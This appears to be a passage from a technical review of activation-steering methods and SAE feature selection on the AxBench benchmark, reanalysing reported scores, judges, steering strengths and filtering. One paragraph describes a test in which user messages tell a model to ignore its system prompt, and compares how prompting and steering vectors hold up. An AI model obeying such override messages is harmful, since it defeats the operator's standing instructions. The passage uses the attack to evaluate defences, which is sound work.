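| SAE | The feature whose label is the concept | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| SAE-A | The SAE feature that best separates the training examples | 0.157 | 0.917 |
| LAT | Main direction among differences between pairs of activations | 0.127 | 0.712 |
| PCA | Main direction of variation in the activations | 0.105 | 0.652 |
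| Linear probe | The direction of a trained classifier | 0.098 | 0.940 |
| Supervised steering vector | One direction trained to make the concept examples likelier | 0.026 | 0.912 |
| Bag of words | A classifier that sees only word counts | – | 0.914 |

Prompting clearly outperformed LoReFT only on the larger model. On Gemma-2-2B they nearly tied, with prompting scoring 0.698 and 0.731 on the two sets of concepts and LoReFT scoring 0.701 and 0.722. On Gemma-2-9B, prompting rose to about 1.07, while LoReFT reached only about 0.77. A larger model follows written instructions better, but DiffMean and SAE vectors hardly benefited from the extra size.

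Steering scores also depended on the layer. On the 9B model, DiffMean scored 0.322 at layer 20 and 0.158 at layer 31, and ReFT-r1 fell from 0.630 to 0.401. Layer 31 seems to be a worse place to intervene. Although each layer has its own list of concepts, the two lists appear to be about equally hard, because prompting, which does not depend on a layer, scored 1.075 on one and 1.072 on the other.

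Wu and colleagues also compared each method with SAE features concept by concept. According to the table in their preprint, ReFT-r1 beat the SAE feature 81.8% of the time and DiffMean beat it 58.7% of the time, but the preprint's text gives 88.0% and 61.6%. ReFT-r1 ranks above DiffMean in both sets of figures, and DiffMean's advantage over SAEs is modest in both. That advantage almost disappears at layer 31 of the 9B model, where DiffMean's average score was 0.158 and the SAE average was 0.140.

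A direction that is good for detection can be almost useless for steering. The linear probe came within 0.002 of the best detection score but scored 0.098 on steering. A probe's training rewards anything that distinguishes the two groups of texts, whether or not the model uses it when generating text. SAE-A, which chooses the SAE feature by its fit to the labelled examples, also raised detection from 0.695 to 0.917 but made steering slightly worse.

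### One direction for both tasks

Wu and colleagues designed ReFT-r1, short for rank-1 representation fine-tuning, to do well on both tests. It learns a single direction w for each concept. For detection, the score of a token with activation hᵢ is

aᵢ = max(0, hᵢ · w)

The dot product hᵢ · w is large when the activation points along w. During training, the method also steers with w. It takes the k highest token scores in the text, averages them to get a number s, and adds the direction to every token with that strength:

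hᵢ′ = hᵢ + s w

Suppose a text has four tokens with scores of 0, 6, 1 and 4, and k is 2. The two highest scores average 5, so every token moves by 5w. Training adjusts w so that this change raises the probability the model gives to the replies that contain the concept. A penalty lowers the scores outside the top k, so that w responds to only a few tokens.

ReFT-r1 differs from a probe because its two formulas are linked. To succeed in training, a direction w must both respond to the concept and cause the model to write about it. If w doesn't respond to the concept, s is small and the model's prediction of the reply improves little, and the prediction also doesn't improve if w responds but doesn't cause the model to write about the concept. ReFT-r1 scored more than twice as high as DiffMean on steering and within 0.004 of it on detection, but it requires running an optimisation for every concept.

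Like an SAE, ReFT-r1 can produce a large dictionary of labelled directions. Wu and colleagues trained such dictionaries for ReFT-r1 and DiffMean on about 16,000 concepts.

### Why counting words works almost as well

AUROC is the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen text with the concept a higher score than a randomly chosen text without it. If two texts with the concept score 3 and 1, and two without it score 2 and 0, the text with the concept scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75.

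By this measure, the bag-of-words classifier, which uses word counts but not word order, scored 0.914 without using the model's activations. The best method that uses activations scored only about 0.03 higher.

The concepts themselves are one likely reason. Texts about casinos contain words such as "bet" and "dealer", and a label that begins with "terms related to" is close to a description of a word list. GPT-4o mini also had instructions to include the concept, so it probably did so explicitly. Text by a person who hinted at gambling without naming it would be a harder test.

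How the benchmark's texts were generated may give classifiers further clues. Texts with the concept match its genre, while the ordinary negatives cover all genres, so a classifier for a programming concept can do well by recognising code. GPT-4o mini wrote the positive examples and Gemma wrote the ordinary negatives, and the two models may favour different words. The hard negatives should make these clues less useful, but a text about computer chips also contains words like "processor", which a word count easily picks up.

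A high detection score on AxBench is therefore weak evidence that a method has found how the model represents a concept. The low score of SAE features is more informative, because they did much worse than a method that doesn't use the model.

The preprint is also not entirely clear about how detection scores are computed. Most methods score each token, and these scores have to be combined into one score per text. One passage describes this step as taking the maximum, and another describes it as taking the mean. The choice could matter because a long text that mentions a casino once might have a high maximum but a low mean.

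AUROC is also not very informative about how well a detector finds rare concepts. Suppose a detector flags 90% of the texts that contain a concept and wrongly flags 10% of the others. If half the texts contain the concept, 90% of the flags are right, but if there are 100 texts without the concept for each one with it, only about 8% are. The published code includes a version of the test with this imbalance, which is closer to searching ordinary text for a particular concept.

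### Objections to the design

AxBench depends heavily on GPT-4o mini, which wrote the examples that contain the concepts, wrote the steering prompts and graded the replies. If its grading favors its own way of working a concept into a text, methods that learned from its examples have an advantage over SAE features, which were trained without them. Synthetic data makes it possible to test hundreds of arbitrary concepts, for which nobody has human-written examples. Testing only a handful would bring back the old problem of hand-picked tests. Wu, Yu and colleagues accept that the methods might perform better with larger and better datasets.

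Label quality is a more serious problem for the conclusion about SAEs. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that Neuronpedia's automatic labels lean towards individual words and miss more abstract concepts, and that this partly explains the poor SAE results. They also tested SAE-A, which uses the training data instead of the labels to pick a feature, but it did not improve steering. Still, because the benchmark scores a feature and its label together, a feature with a wrong label will fail even if it steers perfectly towards something else.

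Five instructions are also very few for choosing among 14 strengths. A single reply can move the average of five by as much as 0.4, so luck will often decide which strength looks best. Scoring on the other five instructions keeps this luck from inflating the result, but a badly chosen strength will still lower it, especially for methods that only work within a narrow range of strengths. This problem doesn't affect prompting, which has no strength to choose.

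Much of this noise cancels out in averages over 500 concepts, since each average is based on 2,500 replies. Scores for individual concepts are much less reliable. Wu, Yu and colleagues repeated training and scoring three times with identical settings on a small development set, and the best scores differed by at most 0.05. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) avoids part of the problem by choosing each concept's training rate from the pooled results on the other 499.

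The strangest part of AxBench's design is that a method gets full marks for putting casinos into an answer about a cooking recipe, where users wouldn't want them. Wu, Yu and colleagues treat this as a normal feature of steering, and note that the unsteered model would give such replies a very low probability. This makes the test clean, because the concept would rarely appear by chance. But people more often want to change how a model answers, and success at inserting topics may not carry over to that. The test also gives no credit for leaving the concept out when it doesn't fit.

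### Scores since the release

The first follow-up came from the same group. Wu, Yu and colleagues argued that steering methods had the wrong training objective. Most of them learn to make replies with the concept more likely, whereas chat models have also learned from comparisons between better and worse replies. Their method, Reference-free Preference Steering (RePS), trains on pairs of replies to the same instruction, one with the concept (y⁺) and one without it (y). With the steering vector added, it tries to increase

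Δ = β · log p(y⁺) / |y⁺| − log p(y) / |y|

Here p is the probability the steered model assigns to a reply, and dividing by the reply's length |y| stops long replies from counting more. The weight β is at least 1 and grows as the reply with the concept becomes less likely under the unsteered model. RePS also trains the opposite case, in which it removes the activation's component along the vector and the ordinary reply should become more likely than the one with the concept.

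BiPO, an earlier preference method, compares the steered model's probabilities with the original model's. Its steering vectors scored only about 0.2 on AxBench. The RePS team suspects that comparing against the original model keeps the steered model too close to its normal behaviour to produce unusual outputs such as a programming answer about the Golden Gate Bridge.

The next table shows the later steering scores on the original concepts. Bold marks the scores above prompting.

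| Method | 2B, layer 10 | 2B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 31 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.698 | 0.731 | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.633 | 0.509 | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| RePS, steering vector | **0.756** | 0.606 | 0.892 | 0.624 |
| RePS, LoRA | **0.798** | **0.793** | 0.631 | 0.633 |
| RePS, LoReFT | **0.758** | **0.805** | 0.757 | 0.759 |
| HyperSteer | – | **0.742** | **1.091** | – |

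RePS beats prompting only on the 2B model, and its plain steering vector does so only at layer 10. On 100 concepts with the larger Gemma-3-12B and Gemma-3-27B, the RePS vector scored 1.230 and 1.269, while prompting scored 1.486 and 1.547. These scores are not comparable with those for Gemma 2, because the researchers let the newer models write up to 768 tokens. They suspected that the old limit of 128 tokens had made prompting look worse than it was.

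A low score on AxBench can come from the training recipe as much as from the idea behind a method. The supervised steering vector came last in the original ranking, with an average of 0.026. Wu, Yu and colleagues trained a very similar vector, also to make the concept examples more likely, but they varied the strength at random during training and searched 72 combinations of settings. Their vector scored between 0.57 and 0.79, better than ReFT-r1 at the same layers.

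HyperSteer, by Sun and colleagues, trains a second network to turn a concept's written description into a steering vector. It is the only entry above prompting on the leaderboard that Wu and colleagues maintain, with an average of 0.917 to prompting's 0.894. However, HyperSteer's average covers only the two layers on which its developers reported results. Prompting averages 0.903 on those layers, which reduces HyperSteer's lead to 0.014. The leaderboard also lists a version of the SAE method with better-chosen features at 0.508.

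HyperSteer's lead over prompting on Gemma-2-9B is only 0.016, which could be noise. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026) reran the prompting baseline on the same model and reported a score of 1.079 with a standard deviation of 0.23. If that is the spread across 500 concepts, the average has a standard error of about 0.01, so it is fairer to say that HyperSteer matches prompting than that it beats it.

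Prompts also work by changing a model's activations, so prompt steering replacement (PSR) methods train an intervention to imitate the changes a steering prompt makes. *Steer Like the LLM* (Heyman and Vandeputte, 2026) reports that its best version outperforms prompting at layer 20 of both Gemma-2 models. The gain comes from a stronger presence of the concept in the replies. On the 2B model, the replies also became noticeably less relevant to the instructions, so part of the higher score reflects a different balance between concept presence and relevance.

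FLAS, a method by Jin and colleagues (2026), has the highest scores. Wizwand's *concept steering*, a third-party leaderboard, lists it at 1.185 on concepts from its training and 1.113 on new ones. Wizwand does not name the model, so the comparison with prompting is uncertain. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026), which tests steering methods for a wider range of side effects, reports that the FLAS team worked at layer 20, the same layer as HyperSteer. If the scores are for a Gemma-2 model under the usual rules, both exceed prompting, and the result on new concepts would be more impressive because the method had no examples of them to learn from.

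Prompting thus no longer wins every comparison on Gemma 2, but steering methods have needed a good deal of training to match it. The steering prompts in *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* average 93 tokens. In *On representation steering* (2025), Zhengxuan Wu, AxBench's first author, argues that even a 400-token steering prompt adds well under 1% to the computation once a conversation reaches a few thousand tokens. Wu therefore rejects the common argument that steering vectors are useful because they save the computation needed to process a prompt.

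The better argument for steering vectors is that they are harder for users to undo. Wu, Yu and colleagues reversed the AxBench task by testing how well methods keep a concept out of the replies. Under normal conditions, prompting was still best, scoring 1.258 on Gemma-3-27B against 1.031 for the RePS vector. They then tested 20 simple rules with user messages that told the model to ignore its system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a conversation. Prompting dropped to 0.275 with the rule placed before the user's message and 0.135 with the rule placed after it, while the RePS vector scored 0.734. Prompting also did worse on the larger models, presumably because they follow the attacker's instructions better too. A user's message cannot switch off a steering vector in the same way, since the vector is not part of the text.

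## Does a low score mean a bad feature or a badly chosen one?

SAE features averaged 0.165 out of 2 on AxBench's steering test, but a feature can score badly for several reasons. The SAE may not have learned a direction that steers towards the concept. It may have learned one that was given the wrong label, or the benchmark may have picked the wrong feature. AxBench's scores cannot distinguish these cases, because the benchmark steers with whichever feature has the concept as its label. Other researchers have since chosen or labelled features differently and reported much higher scores. The gains are real but smaller than the reported scores suggest, and some of them come from leaving out the concepts on which SAEs do worst.

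### Input features and output features

A feature's label describes the texts that activate it, and nothing in SAE training ensures that amplifying the feature produces more such text.

In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) steered Gemma 2 with a feature at layer 8 that responds to the word "primary". When they steered strongly, the model wrote "school" over and over. This makes sense if later layers use the feature as a sign that the current word is "primary", since "school" is a likely next word. By contrast, a feature at layer 22 made the model write about a girl whose hair was a mess, although the words that activated it most had nothing to do with hair.

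Arad and colleagues measure the two roles with separate scores. Both start from the logit lens, which converts a feature's decoder direction into a score for every token in the vocabulary, as if the direction were the model's final activation. The 20 highest-scoring tokens are the ones the feature should promote.

The input score is the share of the feature's trigger tokens that are on this list. To find the trigger tokens, the team takes up to 100 sentences that strongly activate the feature and picks the token in each where the activation is highest.

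The output score measures what happens when someone amplifies the feature. The model reads a neutral opening, "In my experience,", while the researchers raise the feature by a large factor. They then find the listed token that the model ranks highest as the next word, and compute

P = (1 − r/|V|) · p

where r is the token's rank, p is its probability and |V| is the size of the vocabulary. The output score is P with steering minus P without it. The rank hardly matters in practice, because a token with a probability of 0.1 can rank no lower than tenth among hundreds of thousands. The score is therefore close to the probability that the steered model's next word is the likeliest one on the list. It takes about six seconds per feature and needs no labelled examples.

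The team computed both scores for 100 random features at each layer of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. Features in the first half of the network tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero. The pattern reversed in the last third, and features in the layers between usually scored low on both. Only a few features scored high on both, and these often promoted words that go with the words that trigger them. For example, a feature whose top token was "contact" made the model write "lenses".

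Features with high output scores also steered better. The team counted how many listed tokens appeared in each steered text of up to 20 tokens. The average was 0.5 to 0.6 for all features and 1.1 to 1.4 for those with output scores of at least 0.9, while random subsets of the same size showed no significant gain. Part of this result is to be expected, since the filter and the measurement use the same list of tokens. AxBench is a better test because its judge compares the text with the feature's label, which the output score does not use.

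### What filtering adds on AxBench

Arad and colleagues ran AxBench's SAE test on Gemma-2-9B, first with all features and then with only those above a minimum output score. The table shows their results alongside the scores published with AxBench.

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE, published | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE, rerun without a filter | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE, output score at least 0.01 | 0.338 | 0.454 |
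| SAE, output score at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| DiffMean, published | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| ReFT-r1, published | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| Prompting, published | 1.075 | 1.072 |

Compared with the team's own unfiltered run, filtering multiplied the SAE steering score by 1.9 at layer 20 and 1.2 at layer 31. The team reports that filtering makes steering two to three times better, but that figure uses the published scores as the baseline. The unfiltered run is a fairer baseline because its layer 31 score was already nearly three times the published one.

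Arad and colleagues suggest that this jump came from a different sample of instructions or from an unstable judge. They also used a different judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and combined the grades differently. AxBench takes the harmonic mean of the three grades for each reply, while Arad and colleagues first average each grade over five replies and then take the harmonic mean. Suppose that half of a feature's replies get 2 for the concept and 0 for the instruction, the other half get the reverse, and all get 2 for fluency. AxBench scores every reply 0. Averaging first gives grades of 1, 1 and 2 and a score of 3 / (1 + 1 + 0.5) = 1.2, even though no reply was acceptable. Averaging first can never lower a score, so it makes the rerun look better next to the published baselines.

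This undermines the claim that, at layer 31, filtered SAE features are the best of the methods that edit activations along one direction. ReFT-r1's score of 0.401 comes from the original judge and averaging, while SAE features scored 0.387 under the new conditions even without filtering. At layer 20, filtered features score below ReFT-r1 anyway.

The filter also changes which concepts count toward the average, because AxBench pairs each concept with one feature and removing a feature removes its concept. Suppose an SAE scores 1 on two of ten concepts and 0 on the other eight, for an average of 0.2. A perfect filter would raise the average to 1, but a user who wanted one of the other eight concepts would be no better off. The published scores for ReFT-r1 and prompting cover all the concepts. AxBench's leaderboard lists SAEs with better-chosen features at 0.508, exactly the average of 0.546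 and 0.470, so it ranks a score for the concepts left after filtering alongside scores for the full set.

*From Input to Output* (2026) deals with this by plotting the steering score against coverage, the share of concepts that a filter keeps. It tests two filters on 500 concepts at layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B. One uses the output score, and the other has a language model judge whether a feature is likely to steer well from descriptions of its triggers and effects. The area under the curve for the language-model filter was 23.2% larger than with no filter and 30.5% larger than with the output-score filter, which implies that filtering by output score was about 6% worse than not filtering. Arad and colleagues ran their AxBench test only on the 9B model, and the area also counts lenient thresholds, at which the filter removes few features. Still, the result suggests that the benefit of the output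 score depends on the model or on a strict threshold.

### Labels from tagged texts

Better labels are another possible remedy. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, labelled features using eleven Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their own questions with topics such as "baseball". For each feature, they computed the share of each post's tokens on which it was active. If the share exceeded a threshold, they predicted that the post had the tag, and they kept whichever threshold between 5% and 95% worked best.

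Jørgensen and Hansen measured how well a feature matched a tag with an F1 score, the harmonic mean of two rates. One is the share of posts flagged by the feature that have the tag, and the other is the share of tagged posts that the feature flags. If a feature flags 50 posts and 40 of them are among the 80 with the tag, the rates are 0.8 and 0.5, and F1 is 0.62. They adjusted the score as if only one post in a thousand had the tag, so features that often fire on other topics get very low scores. They discarded tags with fewer than 50 posts and features with output scores below 0.001, and kept the 50 best remaining matches.

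Steering Gemma-2-9B with 100 random features under their old Neuronpedia labels gave results similar to AxBench's published SAE scores of 0.14 to 0.19. After relabelling, features for tags from several forums scored about as high as AxBench's LoRA reference, roughly 0.6 for this model. These figures are approximate because the paper shows its scores in a chart.

The full title claims that SAEs "can outperform simple baselines", but they outperform only some of them. A score near 0.6 is well above DiffMean's published scores and about equal to LoRA's. It is higher than ReFT-r1's score at layer 31 but slightly lower at layer 20. LoReFT, at about 0.77, and prompting, at about 1.07, still score higher. Jørgensen and Hansen write that their features are "still not fully competitive with prompting". The title overstates the paper's case, since prompting was the baseline that made AxBench's result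 so discouraging for steering.

The tags also made the test easier. Prompting scored higher with them than with Neuronpedia's labels, probably because "baseball" is a simpler request than a typical automatic label. The pipeline also kept only the best matches, so it chose concepts that the SAE represented unusually well. But easier concepts don't fully explain the results, because the chosen features still steered better than random ones when Jørgensen and Hansen graded them against the old Neuronpedia labels. On the concept grade alone, the gap between steering and prompting mostly closed.

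These results seem to conflict with the finding by Arad and colleagues that a feature's triggers are a poor guide to its value for steering. Jørgensen and Hansen chose features mainly by their triggers, and dropping the output score from the pipeline made only a modest difference. A difference in the kind of trigger may explain the conflict. A feature such as the one for "primary" gets a high input score for responding to particular words. To match a tag, a feature has to be active on at least 5% of the tokens in a post, which favours features that track a topic over a longer passage. Such features may be more likely to keep the model on that topic.

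The judge also gave 0 for the concept to some replies that arguably showed it. The feature for "training" filled a reply with the word "hypertrophy", the growth of muscle through exercise, and the one for "spain" produced computer code with a comment in Spanish. Both replies would have scored 0 overall anyway, because the first also got 0 for fluency and the second 0 for the instruction. But the ornithology feature produced a biography of Walt Disney as a bird that grew up among finches and sparrows, and that reply failed only because it got 0 for the concept. However, the approach may not carry over to other models, since the pair could not steer Llama-3.1-8B well with its public SAEs.

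### Do more interpretable SAEs steer better?

If wrong labels were the main problem, SAEs whose features are easier to label correctly should steer better. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?* by training 90 SAEs across three models (Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-2.5-3B), five SAE designs and six levels of sparsity.

The interpretability score comes from SAEBench, a collection of tests for SAEs. A language model reads 15 passages that activate a feature, writes a description, and then predicts which of 14 further passages activate it. The score is the share of correct predictions, averaged over 100 features per SAE. The steering score comes from steering with the same kind of features under AxBench's rules, using the descriptions as concepts.

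They compared the two rankings with Kendall's tau. Take every possible pair of SAEs and check whether the more interpretable one also steers better. If C pairs agree and D pairs disagree, then, ignoring ties,

τ = (C − D) / (C + D)

Tau is 1 if the rankings are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one reverses the other. Wang and colleagues found a tau of 0.298. The share of pairs that both rankings put in the same order is (1 + τ)/2, or about 65% of the 4,005 pairs, where guessing would give 50%. Interpretability therefore predicts steering performance to some extent, but someone who used it to choose between two SAEs would pick the one that steers worse about a third of the time.

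The link was strongest among the sparsest SAEs, which had about 50 active features per token (tau = 0.54), and disappeared among the densest. Interpretability also poorly predicted which individual features would steer well. When the team steered only with the most interpretable tenth of each SAE's features, average scores fell by 35% on Gemma-2-2B and 19% on Gemma-2-9B, but rose by 10% on Qwen.

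### Choosing features by their effect on confidence

Wang and colleagues propose a different selection rule, the change in token confidence. They amplify a feature on a neutral opening and see how the probability of the model's likeliest next token changes:

ΔC = log(p before) − log(p after)

Here, p is the probability of whichever token is most likely at the time. If steering raises it from 0.2 to 0.8, ΔC is −1.39. If steering lowers it from 0.2 to 0.05, ΔC is +1.39. The rule picks features with large changes in either direction. Unlike the output score, it doesn't depend on which token gains or loses probability, so it finds features with strong effects, whether or not those effects are the right ones.

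| Average steering score | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen-2.5-3B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| All features | 0.133 | 0.171 | 0.142 |
| Chosen by output score | 0.233 | 0.292 | 0.255 |
| Chosen by change in confidence | 0.328 | 0.399 | 0.289 |

The paper reports a 52.52% improvement over the output score, but this figure is a difference in percentage points. The new rule improved on unselected features by an average of 127.6%, compared with 75.1% for the output score. Dividing the new rule's scores by those of the output score gives gains of 41%, 37% and 13%, or about 30% on average.

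Even these gains are probably overestimates. For each SAE, the team formed several sets of features with extreme changes, some with as few as one feature per direction. It then measured how well each set steered and kept the best. Because the team used the same scores to choose the set and to report the result, a set that scored well partly by luck would look better than it is.

Vague labels can also inflate scores. Wang and colleagues cite one feature as an example of strong steering despite modest interpretability. The feature is labeled "words related to actions or processes in various contexts" and scored 1.32, higher than prompting's average on AxBench. Almost any sentence contains a word for an action, so the high score may show only that the label is easy to satisfy. Measuring how often the unsteered model's output already fits each label would catch such cases.

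After selection, tau fell to 0.08, meaning the two scores ranked only about 54% of SAE pairs in the same order. Wang and colleagues conclude that interpretability does not predict steering among the features that steer best. But the interpretability score still describes a general sample of each SAE's features, while the new steering score describes a few selected ones. Averages over so few features are also noisy, which would weaken any correlation. The result is good evidence against choosing an SAE by its interpretability score, but weaker evidence that interpretable features are no better for steering.

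### What labelled data costs an SAE

Together, these studies suggest that SAE features can steer better than AxBench's average score implied. Some features steer well, but choosing features at random or by their automatic labels often misses them. How much this helps the case for SAEs depends on how hard the good features are to find.

The output score and the change in confidence need only a few runs of the model. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) uses only the SAE's decoder weights to predict how strongly one must push a feature. In its example, changing whether the model refused a request took a much weaker push on a feature with many close neighbours in the dictionary than on an isolated one. Rules of this kind preserve the main attraction of an SAE, that it needs no labelled examples.

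Choosing features with labelled data gives up part of that advantage. A forum's tags can label many features at once, which reduces the work per feature, but they cannot label a concept that no user has tagged. Anyone with labelled examples can also compute a DiffMean vector without training an SAE, so the SAE should be compared with DiffMean on the same labels. In AxBench, SAE features chosen by their fit to the labelled examples steered less well than DiffMean.

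Later comparisons are more favourable to SAE features. In *CorrSteer*, Cho, Wu and Koshiyama (2026) record which features are active while Gemma-2-2B answers questions, correlate them with whether the answers are right, and steer with the best feature from each layer. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, this raised accuracy from 52.2% to 55.5%. A contrastive vector (CAA) reached 55.1% and fine-tuning 55.8%, so using an SAE made little difference. On HarmBench, which tests whether a model refuses harmful requests, the SAE method scored 73.8% and CAA 43.1%, but CAA's scores had a standard deviation of 29 points across five runs, so the size of the lead is very uncertain.

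An SAE can also help clean up a vector made from labelled examples. In *Denoising Concept Vectors with Sparse Autoencoders for Improved Language Model Steering*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) find the SAE features that best separate examples with a concept from examples without it. They amplify those features in the activations, then compute DiffMean as usual. On Llama-3.1-8B, this raised the success rate for all six concepts they tried, by between 2 and 16 percentage points. With 50 prompts per concept, that is between one and eight more successes. The method also had two settings to tune that plain DiffMean lacked, with up to 35 combinations.

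Labels do not guarantee a good choice either. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) compared a statistical coefficient for selecting features with the features' measured steering effects. Depending on the model, 21% to 50% of the features with the largest coefficients had steering effects of the opposite sign. At 50%, the coefficient predicts the direction of a feature's effect no better than chance. Picking a single feature may also be part of the problem. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that adding similar features to those chosen by a statistical rule improves steering, as one would expect if an SAE splits a concept across several features.

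### What a fair comparison holds fixed

A fair benchmark should score every method on the same concepts. If a method skips some, the benchmark can count those as failures or plot the score against coverage, as *From Input to Output* does. It can also compare methods only on concepts that pass a filter, but it then needs to rescore the baselines on those concepts, which may be easier for every method.

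A benchmark should also give methods the same labelled examples. It could rank methods that use no labels separately, so that an unsupervised SAE is not compared with a vector trained on 144 examples of the concept being tested. An SAE method that uses labels belongs in the same ranking as DiffMean and ReFT-r1.

The amount of searching matters as much as the data. Testing 35 settings, or a hundred features, gives more chances of a high score by luck than computing a single vector does. The benchmark should limit the number of trials and use separate prompts for choosing features and for scoring, as AxBench already does when choosing steering strengths. The baselines also need rerunning if the instructions, the judge or the way of averaging grades differs.

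It is less clear whether a benchmark should steer equally hard with every method. *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering* (2026) compares methods at strengths that shift the model's output probabilities by the same amount. This prevents a method from scoring higher just because it steers harder, but it can penalise a method that keeps the output fluent under stronger steering.

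For SAEs, a benchmark should report two scores for each concept: the score of the feature that an automatic rule picks, and the score, on fresh prompts, of the best feature that a wide search can find. If only the first is low, the rule has missed a good feature. If both are low, the dictionary probably has no single feature that steers towards the concept. Filtering cannot distinguish these cases, because it discards a concept along with its feature without checking whether another feature would have worked.

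## How strong should steering be, and how is broken text detected?

A steering score depends on the vector, the steering strength, and whether the grader detects broken text. AxBench picks one of 14 strengths for each concept and has GPT-4o mini grade the replies. Other benchmarks choose strengths and grade replies differently, and these choices can change which method scores highest.

### Why a coefficient of 10 can be large or tiny

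Adding a steering vector of length 1 with a coefficient of 10 moves an activation by a distance of 10. How much this matters depends on the activation's original length. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, measured the average length, or norm, of the activations at the layers they steered. It was about 35 in Llama-3.1-8B, 772 in Gemma-2-2B and 1,577 in Qwen3-1.7B. At those layers, a coefficient of 10 is therefore about 29% of the average norm in Llama, 1.3% in Gemma and 0.6% in Qwen.

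Norms also differ between tokens. In the Qwen set-up, the average norm was 1,577 over the prompt but only about 840 over the reply, so a coefficient of 1,000 is 63% of the prompt average and 119% of the reply average. If every prompt token had a norm of 1,577 and the vector were at right angles to the activations, a coefficient of 1,000 would lengthen them by a factor of √(1 + (1000/1577)²), or about 1.18. The pair measured a factor of 1.57. This is probably because a few very long activations raise the average, while most are shorter and lengthen by a larger factor.

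A method can avoid this problem by scaling the push to each token, as Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, do:

h′ = h + α‖h‖v

Here ‖h‖ is the norm of the token's activation and v has length 1, so a strength of 0.5 always adds a vector half as long as the activation. Bhalla and colleagues measure the same quantity after steering, as ‖h′ − h‖ / ‖h‖, which also works for methods that do more than add a vector. For example, their SAE method replaces the activation with the SAE's edited reconstruction, so its edits include the reconstruction error and can never be very small.

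Different methods can work best at different edit sizes, even when those sizes are measured in the same unit. In Bhalla and colleagues' examples of steering Gemma 2 towards yoga, ReFT-r1 produced a sensible passage about a virtual yoga studio at an edit size of 0.3, but at 0.5 the text kept repeating "in the midst of the forest". The best example from the SAE feature needed an edit size of 0.9. A comparison at 0.5 would therefore test ReFT-r1 when it was already too strong and the SAE feature when it was probably too weak.

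### How narrow the useful range can be

An attempt to recreate Golden Gate Claude with the Eiffel Tower and Llama 3.1 8B shows how hard it can be to find a good steering strength. It used an SAE feature at layer 15, where activations had a norm of about 15. Templeton and colleagues had set the bridge feature to ten times its highest activation. The Eiffel Tower feature's highest recorded activation was 4.77, so the same factor would give a strength of about 48, but strengths above 20 almost always produced gibberish.

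The best strength was about half the norm of a typical activation. Below that, the model behaved as usual and didn't mention the tower. Above it, the model mentioned the tower less often because it began writing strings such as "E E E E". The useful range was narrow and varied by prompt. When asked who it was, the model pretended to be a large metal structure at a strength of 8 and wrote repetitive nonsense at 11. When asked for business ideas, it showed no obvious effect at 8 but clearly mentioned the tower at 11, so no single strength would have worked well for both questions.

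Even at the best strength, the steered model scored only 0.44 out of 2 under rules like AxBench's, compared with 1.67 for a prompt that told the model to mention the tower. Part of the gap came from repetition, which also depends on how the model picks its tokens. A lower temperature and a penalty on tokens the model had already used made the text more fluent without reducing mentions of the tower. The useful range of strengths therefore depends partly on the decoding settings, and two teams with the same vector can find different limits. These results cover one concept in one model, so other features may be easier to steer without breaking the text.

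### How the operating point can reverse a ranking

Suppose two methods both break more replies as they make the model mention a concept more often. The numbers in this table are invented.

| Replies that mention the concept | Broken replies, method A | Broken replies, method B |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1% | 8% |
| 40% | 4% | 10% |
| 60% | 20% | 13% |
| 80% | 50% | 18% |

Method A is better for gentle steering and method B for strong steering. A paper that sets both methods to mention the concept in 40% of replies would recommend A, and one that sets both to 60% would recommend B, although neither paper contains a mistake. If a paper instead reports A at 40% and B at 80%, neither method is clearly better, because B mentions the concept more often but also breaks more replies.

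Even when a benchmark tests each method at its own best strength, the ranking depends on how the benchmark weighs broken replies against mentions of the concept. Suppose it subtracts the percentage of broken replies from the percentage that mention the concept. A's best score is 40, at the third strength, and B's is 62, at the fourth, so B ranks higher. But someone who can tolerate at most 5% broken replies should choose A, which reaches 40% within that limit, more than B does. Subtracting the percentages treats one broken reply as canceling out one mention, and users may weigh them differently.

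### Per concept, per method, or the whole curve

Choosing a strength for each concept, as AxBench does, shows how well a method works after careful tuning. This suits methods whose best strength varies a lot, but it hides that variation, so a user may not learn how much tuning the method needs. Xenos and colleagues also tune every method separately for each concept. Their method, Contrastive Covariance Steering (CCS), is a version of difference in means that filters out directions along which other concepts vary more than the target does. It beat the next best steering method on AxBench by 0.28 to 0.32 points. Roughly half of that lead, 0.14 to 0.19 points, came from tuning its two extra settings for each concept instead of using one default for all of them.

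Using one strength per method is closer to how someone would steer towards many concepts without tuning each one. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* does this in its tests of how well methods transfer to other languages and how much training data they need. On Gemma-2-2B, it uses a factor of 0.8 for DiffMean and 14 for RePS, which again shows how little the raw numbers mean. It picks the factor with the best average score on the same prompts it later uses for the English results, and acknowledges that this may make those results look slightly too good.

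This bias grows with the noise in the scores. If 14 strengths are equally good and each average has an independent random error of 0.2, the highest-scoring one will look about 0.34 better than it is. With an error of 0.02, it will look only about 0.03 better. Averages over hundreds of concepts have small errors, so the bias matters much less when choosing one strength per method than when tuning a strength for one concept on a few replies.

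A benchmark can also set a minimum quality and report the largest effect a method achieves above it. For personality traits and emotions, Xenos and colleagues require scores of at least 85% for both fluency and relevance to the prompt. Anthropic similarly looked for a range of steering strengths in which the model kept its abilities. This rule is easy to explain to users, but which method wins can depend on the threshold. In the invented example, A wins if the limit is 5% broken replies, but B wins if it is 20%, reaching 80% to A's 60%.

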